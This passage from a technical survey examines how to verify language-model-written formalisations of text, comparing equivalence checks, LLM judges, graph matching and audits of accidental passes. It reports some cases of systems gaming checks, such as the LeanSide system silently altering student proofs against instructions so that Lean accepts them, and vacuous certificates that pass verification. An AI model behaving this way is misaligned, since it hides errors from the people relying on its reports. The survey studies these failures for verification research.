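Mei and Douglas combined the numerical and vacuity checks with language models that compare each statement with its source. The combination let through fewer wrong statements than GPT-5.5 acting alone as a judge, but it also flagged many more that were labelled correct:

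| Collection | Wrong among accepted, all checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged, all checks | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Some of the improvement comes from the additional language-model checks. Some of the statements were also rightly flagged, since expert review found real defects in 61 of the Beyond Compilation statements labelled correct.

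### When the tests repeat the misreading

Most of these tests depend on a reading of the text, and in an automatic system a language model usually does the reading. If the same model writes the formula and the examples, it may misread the text the same way both times. Suppose it misreads the refund policy as requiring defective items to be unopened. It will write that condition into the rule, then offer "an opened defective item gets a refund" as an example that the rule should reject. The test will pass because the faulty rule does reject that example.

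Raza and Milic-Frayling argue that a concrete example is easier to write than a general formula. Their sample of failed verifications supports this, since the example was wrong in a third of them and the program was wrong in about three-quarters. But if the same misreading affects both the example and the program, the test passes, so the error would not appear in a sample of failures. They found only one shared misreading, of the sentence about Fiona, among the five verified answers that were wrong. Any shared misreading that led to a right answer would have gone unnoticed.

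Using a second model helps less than one might expect. In *HyperLogic*, models from two different companies each formalised the questions. Among the audited questions on which their answers first agreed, both formalisations needed correction in 27.0% of cases, and the text was ambiguous in another 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues take the 27.0% as evidence of shared misreadings. The figure is rough, because they report only percentages, which would fit as few as 63 agreeing questions. Disagreement was more informative, since exactly one formalisation needed correction in 81.1% of the cases where the answers differed.

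Wang and colleagues give an example of two models making the same mistake. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer plans a tour of cities to buy a list of goods and may skip cities where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. Tests written by either model for the other's program might well have required the full tour too.

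The objection applies to some tests more than others. A contradiction is a fault regardless of how the model read the text, and a contradiction revealed the Fresnel error after the language models had approved the statement. Tests from outside the system, such as the Codeforces hacks in *Verus-SpecGym*, also avoid the problem.

The tests are also easier for people to judge than formulas. A shop manager who cannot read logic can still say whether an opened, defective item should get a refund. Zhang and colleagues had a human expert review both formalisations and the situations the checks had flagged, even when the two answers agreed. They accept that some shared misreadings may remain.

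## The case for comparing the formalisation with the text's meaning

Further queries can show that a formalisation is wrong, but one that passes them may still contain an error that an untried query would expose. Some researchers therefore accept a formalisation only if it means the same as the text. A solver works only on formulas, so this test needs a second formal version of the text's meaning. A single solver call can then check whether the two versions agree in every situation.

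### The equivalence query

Two formulas are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false. To test this, the solver searches for such a situation:

```
not (candidate <-> reference)
```

If the query is satisfiable, the solution is a situation in which the two formulas differ. If it is unsatisfiable, they are equivalent. For the refund rule with the omitted constraint, the two formulas are:

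```
reference:  D or (W and U and not S)
candidate:  D or (W and U)
```

The solver finds the only case in which they differ, which is a sound, unopened sale item returned in time. Random tests could easily miss that case. The query also detects the two errors that sometimes cancel each other, because the solver will return one of the five cases in which they don't cancel.

When a formalisation has several premises, it helps to search in each direction separately. "Candidate and not reference" finds situations that the candidate allows and the reference excludes, and "reference and not candidate" finds the opposite. If the model writes the refund policy as three one-way rules and omits R3, only the first search finds anything, such as a sound item that was returned late and still refunded, so the candidate is too weak. If the candidate contradicts itself, the second search finds every situation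 that the reference allows, so a vacuous formalisation also fails the check.

Equivalent formalisations give the same answer to every query that uses their vocabulary, so a wrong formalisation cannot pass an equivalence check by accident if the reference is right. That condition matters, because Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 39% of FOLIO's records. The check also requires both formulas to use the same symbols, and in full first-order logic the solver may run out of time, because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas.

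### Readings derived from a grammar

Clark and Katz built their system, FOL-Proof, to work without reference formulas. It derives its own from the sentence, with a grammar in place of a language model:

1. A program checks that the candidate is a well-formed formula.
2. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English. For "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", it returns one analysis in which the students use the telescope and another in which the teacher has it.
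3. A second program lists the possible orders of the quantifiers in each analysis, which decide whether all the students saw the same teacher.
4. Fixed rules turn each of these readings into first-order logic. If the rules do not cover a construction, that reading gets no formula.
5. The system matches the names of predicates, such as "saw" and "see", but does not match synonyms.
6. Z3 runs the equivalence query on the candidate and each reading.

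FOL-Proof certifies a candidate that is equivalent to at least one reading. It rejects a candidate only if it has searched all the analyses and none of the readings it could translate is equivalent. If the search is incomplete or Z3 times out, it abstains.

The fixed rules depend on conventions that the grammar can't supply. RuleTaker, a synthetic benchmark of facts and rules, treats "the cat" as the name of one object, while PrOntoQA uses a predicate for being a cat. Clark and Katz wrote a set of conventions for each benchmark with help from a language model, and tested the resulting rules on benchmark cases. FOL-Proof's scores on those benchmarks may therefore partly reflect a good fit with their conventions, and a new subject area needs its own set.

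The rules also cover only part of English. They exclude most relative clauses and pronouns that refer to another sentence. The refund policy contains both, so FOL-Proof would probably abstain on it.

### Language models as judges

Two checks that take less compute use language models. In the first, a model acts as a judge and decides whether the formula matches the sentence. In the second, called a round trip, a model translates the formula back into English and the result is checked for changes. Clark and Katz compared both with FOL-Proof on correct formulas and on copies with a single edit, such as a reversed implication, a swapped quantifier or a deleted condition. They confirmed that each edit changed the formula's meaning. They used ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LongFaithCheck, their own set of 2,000 longer sentences paired with formulas, half of which are wrong.

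Each cell gives the share of correct formulas accepted, then the share of wrong ones rejected.

| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Best single judge | 80.1%, 97.8% | 94.6%, 98.4% | 98.8%, 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4%, 61.1% | 97.1%, 64.9% | 99.9%, 26.8% |
| Round trip, comparing formulas | 90.3%, 22.0% | 94.2%, 16.0% | 0.9%, 98.8% |
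| Round trip, comparing English clauses | 53.0%, 86.3% | 97.7%, 97.6% | 59.1%, 68.4% |

FOL-Proof's perfect scores apply to sentences within its range. On ProofWriter's full set of reference formulas it accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

The majority vote rejected far fewer wrong formulas than the best judge, because the other two judges accepted too much and outvoted it.

The round trip that compares formulas has a more basic flaw, which is that it never uses the original sentence. It translates the candidate into English and back into a formula, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the refund rule lacks "not S", accurate translations in both directions reproduce the faulty rule, which then passes. On LongFaithCheck, the models made so many mistakes during the round trip that almost every formula failed, right or wrong. Comparing the English with the original sentence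 avoids the flaw, but the result then depends on a language model's comparison.

The three judges were small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would judge, although even GPT-5.5 approved some wrong statements in the comparison by Mei and Douglas.

An unreliable judge can also make results worse when a system revises whatever the judge rejects. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, worked out limits on this effect. Suppose a system returns a correct formalisation for a share c of problems, and for a share w it returns a wrong one that passes all its checks. The system then adds a judge that rejects a share f of those correct formalisations and approves a share m of the wrong ones. If the series of candidates for each problem stays the same, the new share of problems with a wrong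 formalisation that passes lies within these limits:

```
m × w  <=  new share  <=  w + c × f
```

With c = 70%, w = 20%, f = 10% and m = 25%, the new share could be as low as 5% or as high as 27%. The share can rise only if the judge rejects correct formalisations and the system then moves on to wrong ones that pass.

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on mathematics and everyday reasoning, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They found that a system that prioritised satisfying the proof checker kept changes of meaning that the judge had already flagged. However, they scored the final results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had also written the formalisations, so it may have approved some of its own misreadings.

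### Readings that no reader would choose

Clark and Katz also ran FOL-Proof on formulas the three small models had written. It agreed with the reference formulas in at least 99.7% of cases on every benchmark, but accepted 52 formulas that differed from the reference. All 52 involved the scope of a quantifier or a negation.

| Sentence pattern | Reference | Reading that FOL-Proof accepted | Cases |
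|---|---|---|---|
| "Some A admires every B" | one A admires them all | each B has an admirer, possibly a different one | 5 |
| "Some A is not P" | at least one A is not P | no A is P | 5 |
| "As are not B" | no A is B | not every A is B | 42 |

Clark and Katz reasonably treat the first pattern as ambiguous and its alternative reading as legitimate. They accept that speakers do not normally intend the other two readings. If a faithful formalisation must express a *reasonable* reading, 47 of the 52 were errors. A system that accepts any grammatical reading becomes more lenient as a sentence becomes more ambiguous. For "Sale items are not refundable", it would accept a formula that rules out a refund for only one sale item.

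### What certification costs in coverage

Clark and Katz also tested FOL-Proof as a filter in front of a program that answers questions by applying rules. Under the strict policy, the program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the query and every premise. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the accuracy on those questions.

| Translations used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
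|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, unchecked | 46.7%, 87.2% | 70.5%, 88.9% | 53.4%, 98.8% |
| First usable one, unchecked | 89.8%, 85.2% | 96.5%, 88.4% | 51.9%, 98.6% |
| Certified only | 25.5%, 100% | 70.2%, 100% | 56.7%, 100% |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 89.8%, 88.0% | 96.6%, 96.1% | 87.4%, 100% |

When the system used only certified translations, every answer it gave was right, and it correctly answered 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of all questions on the three benchmarks. It cannot answer a question if even one premise is uncertified, which leaves many ProofWriter questions unanswered. The policy in the last row gave many more correct answers on all three benchmarks, but 12% of its answers on ProofWriter were wrong.

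Some of the improvement under the strict policy came from answering easier questions. The first usable translations, which were unchecked, gave correct answers to 85.2% of all the ProofWriter questions they answered, but to 92.7% of the 5,116 that the strict policy could also answer. Certification still removed 372 wrong answers from those 5,116 questions and introduced none.

The unchecked results may seem to reveal how common accidental passes are. The best single models had 87% to 99% accuracy on the questions they answered, while only 66% to 74% of the sentence translations matched the reference. But the difference between these figures is not a rate of accidental passes. For one thing, many of the translations that failed to match were not valid formulas, so they left questions unanswered instead of producing right or wrong answers. The scores that Clark and Katz report make it possible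 to separate the two groups:

| Benchmark | Matches the reference | Valid but different | Not a valid formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 66.1% | 7.3% | 26.5% |
| RuleTaker | 72.7% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| PrOntoQA | 73.6% | 22.2% | 4.2% |

The two figures also differ in that one counts sentences and the other counts questions, each of which depends on several sentences. If a model translated each sentence correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten sentences of a problem right only 35% of the time. The sentence figures also pool distinct translations from three models, while the accuracy figures come from the best model on each benchmark. On PrOntoQA, the program gives no answer if it can derive neither the query nor its opposite, so a wrong translation often produces no answer rather than an accidentally correct one. Measuring how often wrong formalisations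 give the right answer would require checking the formulas behind each correct answer.

### Optimisation models as graphs

In optimisation, two different models can have the same best value. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car maker that wants the highest revenue from a limited number of labour-hours. A sedan takes one hour and earns $30, and an SUV takes two hours and earns $50. The faulty model adds a limit of 40 cars in total. According to the paper, with 80 hours the best plan under both models is 40 SUVs, for $2,000.

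The arithmetic is wrong. A sedan earns $30 per hour and an SUV only $25, so the correct model recommends 80 sedans for $2,400, and a comparison of the two values would catch the error. The example works if a sedan earns $20:

| Labour-hours | Correct model | Model with the extra limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |
| 200 | 100 SUVs, $5,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |

ORGEval therefore compares the structure of the models instead of their best values. It represents each model as a graph with one node for every variable and one for every constraint. A line joins each variable to every constraint that contains it, and is labelled with the variable's coefficient there. The nodes hold the remaining data, such as a constraint's limit or whether a variable must be a whole number. In the car example, the extra limit appears as an extra node. Two models match if renaming and reordering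 the variables and constraints of one turns it into the other.

To test for a match, ORGEval gives each node a colour based on its own data and its neighbours' colours, and repeats this until the pattern stops changing. If the two graphs end with different numbers of nodes in each colour, the models differ. Equal numbers do not always prove a match, but they do when a certain kind of symmetry is present, so ORGEval also checks for that. Every reference model in the accompanying benchmark of 394 problems has this symmetry.

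The graph comparison doesn't require solving the problem, which is useful when a problem is hard or has no solution. Wang and colleagues filled in each model with five random sets of data. For more than 60% of the models, infeasible data made it impossible to compare best values. Among the others, about 6% of the comparisons gave different verdicts on different data. The graph comparison always gave the same verdict. For problems that no solver had yet finished, it took 32 seconds on average.

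The disadvantage is that ORGEval rejects many correct models. Suppose a model measures unused labour-hours with an extra variable s, and writes x + 2y + s = 80 with s ≥ 0 in place of x + 2y ≤ 80. Both versions allow the same production plans, but their graphs differ. Wang and colleagues reject the second version deliberately, because they want models to follow the text closely. The best language models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, scored 54.8%, and some of their rejected answers may have been correct models in a different form.

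### Certificates for optimisation models

A solver can compare what two optimisation models allow, however differently they are built. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use this to check whether the mathematics that a language model writes for a problem agrees with its code. Their system runs three searches:

- a plan that the mathematics allows and the code excludes
- a plan that the code allows and the mathematics excludes
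- two plans that the mathematics and the code rank differently

If all three searches fail and both models have at least one solution, ORSMT certifies them as equivalent. It ignores auxiliary variables such as s in the car example, so they cannot cause a false mismatch.

In one of its cases, a reversed inequality did not affect the answer. The problem asks how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make. A language model's mathematical formulation requires at least as many planes as boats, but its code requires at least as many boats as planes. Both give the expected value of 623, because the best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else. ORSMT found a plan that only the formulation allows (one plane) and one that only the code allows (one boat and one train).

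Zhang and colleagues also measured how often comparing best values misses a change. They made single edits to optimisation models and kept the 10,781 that the solver had proved to change which solutions are allowed or preferred.

| Edit | Proved changes | Missed by comparing best values |
|---|---|---|
| delete a constraint | 2,619 | 53.5% |
| tighten a limit | 2,330 | 36.5% |
| reverse or change a relation | 2,420 | 13.2% |
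| allow fractions | 1,240 | 63.6% |
| alter a coefficient | 2,172 | 62.7% |

Overall, the comparison missed 43.8%. A program made these edits, so the figures are not error rates for language models, but they show how easily such errors can go unnoticed. The proof also avoids counting harmless edits as errors. Of the 2,926 deleted constraints, 298 were redundant, so the model without them was equivalent to the original.

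In a smaller test, graph comparison caught all 562 changed models but accepted only 288 of 787 equivalent ones, which matches the number of pairs that differed only in names or order. Comparing best values accepted 613 of the equivalent models, but it missed 197 of the changed ones and was inconclusive for another 52.

ORSMT's certificates are reliable only if, before calling the solver, the system translates the mathematics correctly, captures the model that the code builds, and matches the variables of the two. The system handles only linear models, and each certificate covers one set of data. If a step fails or the solver runs out of time, the result is "undecided". With a ten-second limit, the system decided 94.6% of 3,034 problems, but only four of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

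More importantly, these certificates compare the mathematics with the code, and both may misrepresent the text. In one problem about tour packages, the mathematics and the code both left out two minimum quality requirements and gave a plan to buy nothing, at zero cost, when the correct plan costs 16,300. They differed only in one capacity limit, and after the system removed that difference, both still gave the same useless plan.

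To catch requirements missing from both the mathematics and the code, ORSMT can translate the text's requirements separately and check both against that translation. In an audit of 654 pairs of mathematics and code, it certified 293, found that 54 broke an explicit requirement and 75 failed only a symmetry condition, and left 232 undecided. The separate translation can also contain mistakes.

### Two formalisations of the same text

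Another way to get a reference is to formalise the text twice and compare the results. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) does this with pairs of language-model agents that cannot see each other's work. A solver checks whether their formalisations are equivalent. If they differ, the solver produces a concrete case where they disagree, and the text's author decides which version is right.

The first study covered the written requirements of four hardware designs. Shashank compared several rules for accepting that a design meets a requirement. For correct designs, the table shows how many of 104 formalised requirements each rule accepts. For faulty designs, it shows how many of 244 violated requirements each rule wrongly accepts.

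| Rule | Accepted on correct designs | Wrongly accepted on faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's version holds | 92 | 56 |
| Both versions hold | 77 | 10 |
| Both hold and are equivalent, given the other requirements | 31 | 0 |
| Both hold and are equivalent in every situation | 7 | 0 |

The third rule ignores differences that arise only in cases the other requirements rule out. In the refund example, suppose the policy also states that the shop unwraps every sale item before selling it. Then no sale item is unopened, so a rule without "not S" gives the same decisions as the correct one. A strict comparison would reject it anyway. In Shashank's study, the looser comparison accepted 24 more requirements without accepting a violation, although all 24 came from one of the four designs. It still left most requirements for a person to review.

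Disagreement between the two agents was a reliable warning. They disagreed on 45 requirements, and each time at least one of them had made a real error. They agreed on the other 11, but both were wrong on two of these because of an ambiguous sentence about how a circuit should take turns between requests.

A second study, on computer programs, shows how agreement can hide a problem. A gift card has a $500 limit, and a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must refuse any load "that would take it over" the limit. On an empty card, a load of $495.01 stays under the limit, but the bonus takes the balance to $500.01. Read literally, the text requires the program to accept the load and then break the limit. Both agents, and the three language models that wrote programs for the task, counted the bonus towards the limit when deciding whether to refuse a load, which removes the conflict.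 The system therefore certified all three programs, although each refuses a load that it should accept under the literal reading.

Shashank counts these as three false certificates because the study's reference follows the literal reading. A reader could defend the agents' interpretation, and under it their formalisations were faithful. But the text's author should have had the chance to choose between the two readings, and the agents' agreement made the question look settled.

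The two agents in each pair were copies of the same Claude model, so their shared misreadings are not surprising. Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem, since such models also shared errors in *HyperLogic*. A better signal came from a third agent, which had listed the ambiguous phrases in each text beforehand. In all three tasks where the pair agreed on a reading that the reference rejects, the phrase was on that list.

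Shashank then added another agent, told to adopt whichever reading of a listed phrase the first two had not chosen. If this changed the meaning of a requirement, the system asked the author about it. Across ten programming tasks, the extra agent eliminated the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A refined rule held back only three. Shashank designed the extra step after seeing the gift-card failure, and the refined rule after seeing these counts, so the results may be worse on other tasks.

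## How often right answers rest on wrong formalisations

The three views disagree first about how often a wrong formalisation gives the right answer. People who judge a formalisation by its answer expect this to be rare, while those who ask for more queries, or for a comparison with the text, expect it to be common enough to matter. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because they count these accidental passes as successes. Settling it requires examining the formalisations behind the right answers, which few groups have done.

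Their results involve two rates. The *pass rate* is the share of unfaithful formalisations that give the right answer. The other rate is the share of right answers that rest on an unfaithful formalisation. It also depends on how often the model writes unfaithful formalisations, so it can be low even when the pass rate is high.

### All the right answers of one model on optimisation problems

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, which presents a system called OPT-Kraken for repairing optimisation programs written by language models, reports the most complete audit. The researchers took 801 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash at problems from six benchmarks. Each attempt consisted of a mathematical model and solver code, and counted as right if it gave the expected optimal value or solver status. 359 attempts counted as right and 442 as wrong. The researchers then read the model and code behind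 all 359 right results and found that four (1.1%) misrepresented the problem.

In one case, the task was to use as few boxes as possible, and the program left out a requirement to use at least five large ones. The best plan uses 20 small boxes and six large ones, which meets the missing requirement anyway, so the minimum is 26 boxes with or without it.

In another problem, a customer who buys chairs from supplier A must also buy at least 10 chairs from supplier B. The program required 10 orders from B instead, which is 100 chairs. This over-constrains the problem, but the minimum cost of 4,000 is still correct because the cheapest plan buys only from supplier C, so the rule never applies.

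The third program had to find the network path from A to E with the greatest bandwidth, where a path's bandwidth is that of its slowest link. The data gave different figures for the two directions of a link, but the program made them equal. The bandwidth was still 84, because this changed only links that the best path (A, C, D, E) doesn't use and didn't open a better path. Asking for the best path from E to A could well have exposed the error.

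The last case is the most troubling because the plan may be useless even though the value is right. The program confused the signs for shortage and surplus in an inventory calculation, so the penalty for shortages did not apply to unmet demand. The correct model has a plan that meets all demand with no penalties, for a total of zero. The faulty model also reaches zero, but it can do so with a plan that leaves customers without goods.

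In all four cases, the error did not affect the optimal value. No program produced the right number through a lucky combination of mistakes, which would be unlikely with so many possible numbers.

The paper also reports on the wrong results. For 339 of the 442, an automatic screening step had found signs of an error that called for follow-up, and reviewers with expertise in operations research compared these with the problem text. Together the two reviews show how well the answer check sorted faithful programs from unfaithful ones:

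| Result | Faithful | Unfaithful | Text leaves it open | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 355 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | 9 | 321 | 9 | 103 |

Of the 325 programs confirmed to be unfaithful, 4 (1.2%) passed the check. If every undecided and unreviewed program was also unfaithful, the rate would be 4 out of 437 (0.9%). The check also errs in the other direction, since nine faithful programs had wrong results. According to the paper, this may be due to faulty reference answers or failures during execution.

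This is good evidence that accidental passes are rare for numerical answers, but the count is only four, and a 95% confidence interval for their share among right answers runs from about 0.4% to 2.8%. Errors that pass are also the hardest for a reader to notice, because nothing in the result points to them. Reviewers who know that a value is right may read less suspiciously than those looking for the cause of a failure.

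In the *ORSMT* experiments, by contrast, comparing optimal values missed 43.8% of the meaningful edits that a program had made to optimisation models. If DeepSeek's own errors had passed at that rate, about 250 would have gone uncaught alongside the 321 that were caught. Reviewers would then have had to miss 246 of those 250, which is unlikely even if they were careless. The two sets of errors probably differ. Each *ORSMT* edit changed only one thing, whereas a language model that fails more than half its problems may make several mistakes at once. Some of its mistakes are also in the code that implements the model or reports the result, and these usually change the number directly. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* classified errors from four ways of generating programs without extra training, and put about a quarter of them in this group. A better model whose only remaining fault is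 one forgotten constraint would make fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but a larger share of its errors might pass the check.

### Verdicts proved from contradictory premises

Canoğlu and Qara give the clearest count for questions with three labels. In their system, Prover9 changed 378 verdicts from Uncertain. Of these, 69 rested on contradictory premises, and all 69 became True. The expected label was True in 28 of the 69, False in 28 and Uncertain in 13. The contradictory formalisations therefore gave the right answer in half of the 56 cases where the expected label was True or False.

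The problem about Michelle shows how such a contradiction can stay hidden. It has 35 premises, and the question is whether Michelle is creative. GPT-5 Nano derived three facts, stopped and answered Uncertain. The premises lead further:

1. Michelle pursues her passions, so she is open-minded.
2. If she is open-minded, she is either curious or able to find unique solutions, but not both. She is curious or explores new ideas, and she does not explore new ideas, so she must be curious. She therefore can't find unique solutions.
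3. If she did exactly one of two things, embrace uncertainty or think outside the box, she could find unique solutions. She can't, and she does embrace uncertainty, so she must also think outside the box.
4. Everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. Michelle can't.

The model formalised the last rule with an inclusive "or", so thinking outside the box was enough to trigger it, and the premises contradicted one another.

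If the "or" is exclusive, Michelle must also bring joy to adults. Other premises establish that she inspires children, and if she were creative, she would do only one of these. She is therefore not creative, and the expected label is False.

Reading the "or" as inclusive is unreasonable here because it makes the whole text contradict itself, though that only becomes apparent after combining nine premises. A reader could defend it if the sentence stood alone, especially since several other premises add "but not both" and this one doesn't. The verdict happened to be wrong in this case, but the same formulas would have "proved" any other statement about Michelle, and the system would have scored a point for each one whose expected label was True.

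The counts that Canoğlu and Qara report show why leaving such verdicts unchanged would lower the score on ProverQA, the benchmark with 66 of the 69 cases:

| Expected label | Contradictory cases on ProverQA | Scored now, as True | Scored if left as Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 27 | right | wrong |
| False | 28 | wrong | wrong |
| Uncertain | 11 | wrong | right |

Without the 66 contradictory cases, 133 of 138 changes would be right (96.4%) instead of 160 of 204. But the system would lose 27 right answers and regain only 11, a net loss of 16 out of 1,050 answers (210 problems for each of five models), which accounts for the 1.5-point drop in accuracy. The answers to the 28 cases labelled False would change from True to Uncertain and still be wrong. Accuracy doesn't measure whether an answer relies on a contradiction, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the fault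 in place.

The 28 lucky results are 8.6% of the 326 changes that were right. The true share of right changes with a faulty formalisation is probably higher, because Z3 tested the premises only for contradictions and nobody compared the formulas behind the other 298 with the text. The 8.6% can't be applied to all of the system's right answers, because most of those came from the language model's own verdict and the changes are an unusual sample. A contradictory formalisation always yields a proof, so it always changes the verdict and enters the count, while one that has only lost a premise often proves nothing and leaves the verdict at Uncertain.

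### Steps in human-written proofs

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, audited single reasoning steps instead of final answers. They used P-FOLIO, which adds proofs written by people to the FOLIO benchmark. Each proof step states a claim and cites the premises or earlier steps that support it. The dataset supplied formulas for the premises, the model o3-mini translated the claims into logic, and Z3 checked whether each claim followed from its cited support. Contradictory support did not count. Of the 1,305 steps that reached this check, 1,075 passed.

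Ansari and Liza compared 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed with their translations, and judged 46 of the translations faithful (92%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 97%). Of the other four, three were stronger than the original claim and one had a different meaning.

The stronger translations are less harmful than they sound. Suppose the claim is "A or B, or both" and the model translates it as "exactly one of A and B". If the premises prove the translation, they also prove the claim, so the step should pass. The translation can still cause an error later, if another step cites it as support and draws a conclusion that the original claim wouldn't justify. In Michelle's problem, the opposite misreading was in the condition of a premise and caused an error immediately. For a conclusion, translations that are too weak are the greater concern, because the premises may prove the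 translation but not the claim. The sample contained no conclusions translated too weakly.

The remaining mismatch could mislead, because the model had turned a predicate, which describes a property, into the name of an individual. The same kind of error appears in a step that failed the check. In the dataset, "Wildfeed" is a property that some programme has, but o3-mini wrote a formula about an individual called Wildfeed, and that step failed because the premises contain nothing about such an individual. In the audited step, the altered formula passed, but a proof of it may not support what the human author wrote. One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

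If the sample is typical, about 86 of the 1,075 passed steps have an unfaithful translation. Of the 230 steps that failed, 39 still failed when Z3 could use all of a problem's premises, and Ansari and Liza traced 11 of those to translation errors. Nobody checked the other 191 for translation errors, but unless such errors were common there too, most unfaithful translations passed. The check has only two possible outcomes, and the same one is expected for every step.

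Ansari and Liza also found accidental passes that they were not looking for, in formulas that came with the benchmark rather than from a language model under test. Before checking any steps, they discarded every problem whose dataset formulas did not entail the expected label. In the 386 problems that passed this answer check, seven steps still failed because a dataset formula misrepresented its sentence. In one premise, for example, Bob is a businessman who owns Microsoft, but in its formula he is only a "business person", a broader category that includes businesswomen. The answer check missed this error because the problem's formulas still entailed the expected label, but it came to light when a step that concluded "Bob is a businessman" failed.

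Correct reasoning may also be easier to translate than mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs. Experts judged that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose, which left matrices of incompatible sizes being multiplied. A faithful translation would not compile, and the system, which revises its code until Lean accepts it, silently corrected the slip, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. An audit limited to correct source texts would miss most of this.

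### Right verdicts with empty proofs

In one example from program verification, the proof is formally sound and the verdict is correct, but the two are largely unrelated. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. One language-model agent writes a specification in Lean from the description, without access to the tests. Another translates the tests, and a third writes code that connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, with one test in each altered to conflict with the description.

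One annotator with professional experience of Lean examined 60 of the resulting certificates, 15 from each of four models. All 60 had the right verdict, "conflict". The annotator scored each one on how well it represented the description and the test, whether the connecting code was honest, and whether the conflict was real. Eight fell short, of which two were weak, meaning they did not fully capture the intended behaviour, and six were spurious, the label for the lowest scores.

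One spurious certificate concerns a task in which saving a figure should succeed. The altered test required an error instead, which was a real conflict. But the specification had no way to represent an error, so the connecting code marked the test as failed without comparing anything with the result it required. The formal problem therefore no longer depended on the test, and the proof would have gone through for any required result, including the correct one. Biyani and Dvijotham call the proof vacuous, although contradictory premises aren't the cause.

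One weak certificate came from a task about copying data without changing its type. The specification set every field of the copy equal to the original, which matched the description but left out the mechanism that had gone wrong. The conflict was genuine, but the proof showed little more than that a copy is identical to its source.

Every altered task contains a conflict, so a system that always reported one would score perfectly on them. The original tasks, with their tests intact, provide the second query needed to detect this. The last column below gives the share of original tasks on which each model's version of the system wrongly reported a conflict.

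| Model | Faithful | Weak | Spurious | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 1 | 2 | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 12.0% |

The models with more spurious certificates also raised more false alarms. Four models with 15 certificates each are too few to prove a connection, but the pattern is what we would expect if some proofs do not depend on the test. The overall figure of 13% depends on giving each model equal weight.

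An audit of mathematical proofs found a much larger share of empty ones. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used Lean to choose among a model's answers to the problems in MATH-500. A small language model turned each problem and candidate answer into a formal statement, and a prover tried to prove it. The prover succeeded for at least one answer on only 28% of the problems, and a manual audit judged about 43% of the proofs faithful. The others proved statements that were true but irrelevant, or trivial identities of the form X = X. A proof that 12 = 12 doesn't support 12 as the answer, since 13 = 13 is just as easy to prove.

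The audit covers proved statements, not right answers, so it doesn't give a rate of accidental passes. It does show that accidental passes can occur even when a problem has many possible answers, if the query has only two outcomes. In the optimisation study the solver had to produce the number itself, but in the audit the number was already in the statement and the prover could only succeed or fail.

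### What the comparison supports

The audits differ in what they sampled and in what counted as a fault:

| Source | Passes examined | Not faithful | Outcomes of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* | all 359 right results | 1.1% | an optimal value or solver status |
| Canoğlu and Qara | 326 right changes of verdict, for contradictions only | at least 8.6% | three labels |
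| Ansari and Liza | 50 of 1,075 passed steps | 8% | follows or does not |
| Biyani and Dvijotham | 60 certificates | 13% | conflict, no conflict or inconclusive |
| Bourigault and colleagues | a sample of proved statements | about 57% | proved or not |

The share was lowest in the only check that required the solver to produce a number. Faulty formalisations also passed less often in that check. About 1% of the unfaithful optimisation programs gave the right result, compared with 28 of the 69 contradictory formalisations (41%). This agrees with the probability argument that accidental passes are more likely when there are few possible answers.

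The gap between 1% and 41% cannot, however, be attributed to the answer space alone. The optimisation figure comes from one model's first attempts, and the other from five different models on logic puzzles, after each had already answered Uncertain. The errors differ even more, since the optimisation reviewers counted any departure from the text, while the 69 logic cases all share one fault, a contradiction, which always produces the verdict True. Their pass rate is therefore the share of cases in which True was expected. If the two proof attempts had been made in the reverse order, all 69 verdicts would have been False, and a different 28 would have been right. A contradiction in an optimisation program would normally leave it with no solution, so this type of error would rarely pass there, whatever the number of possible answers.

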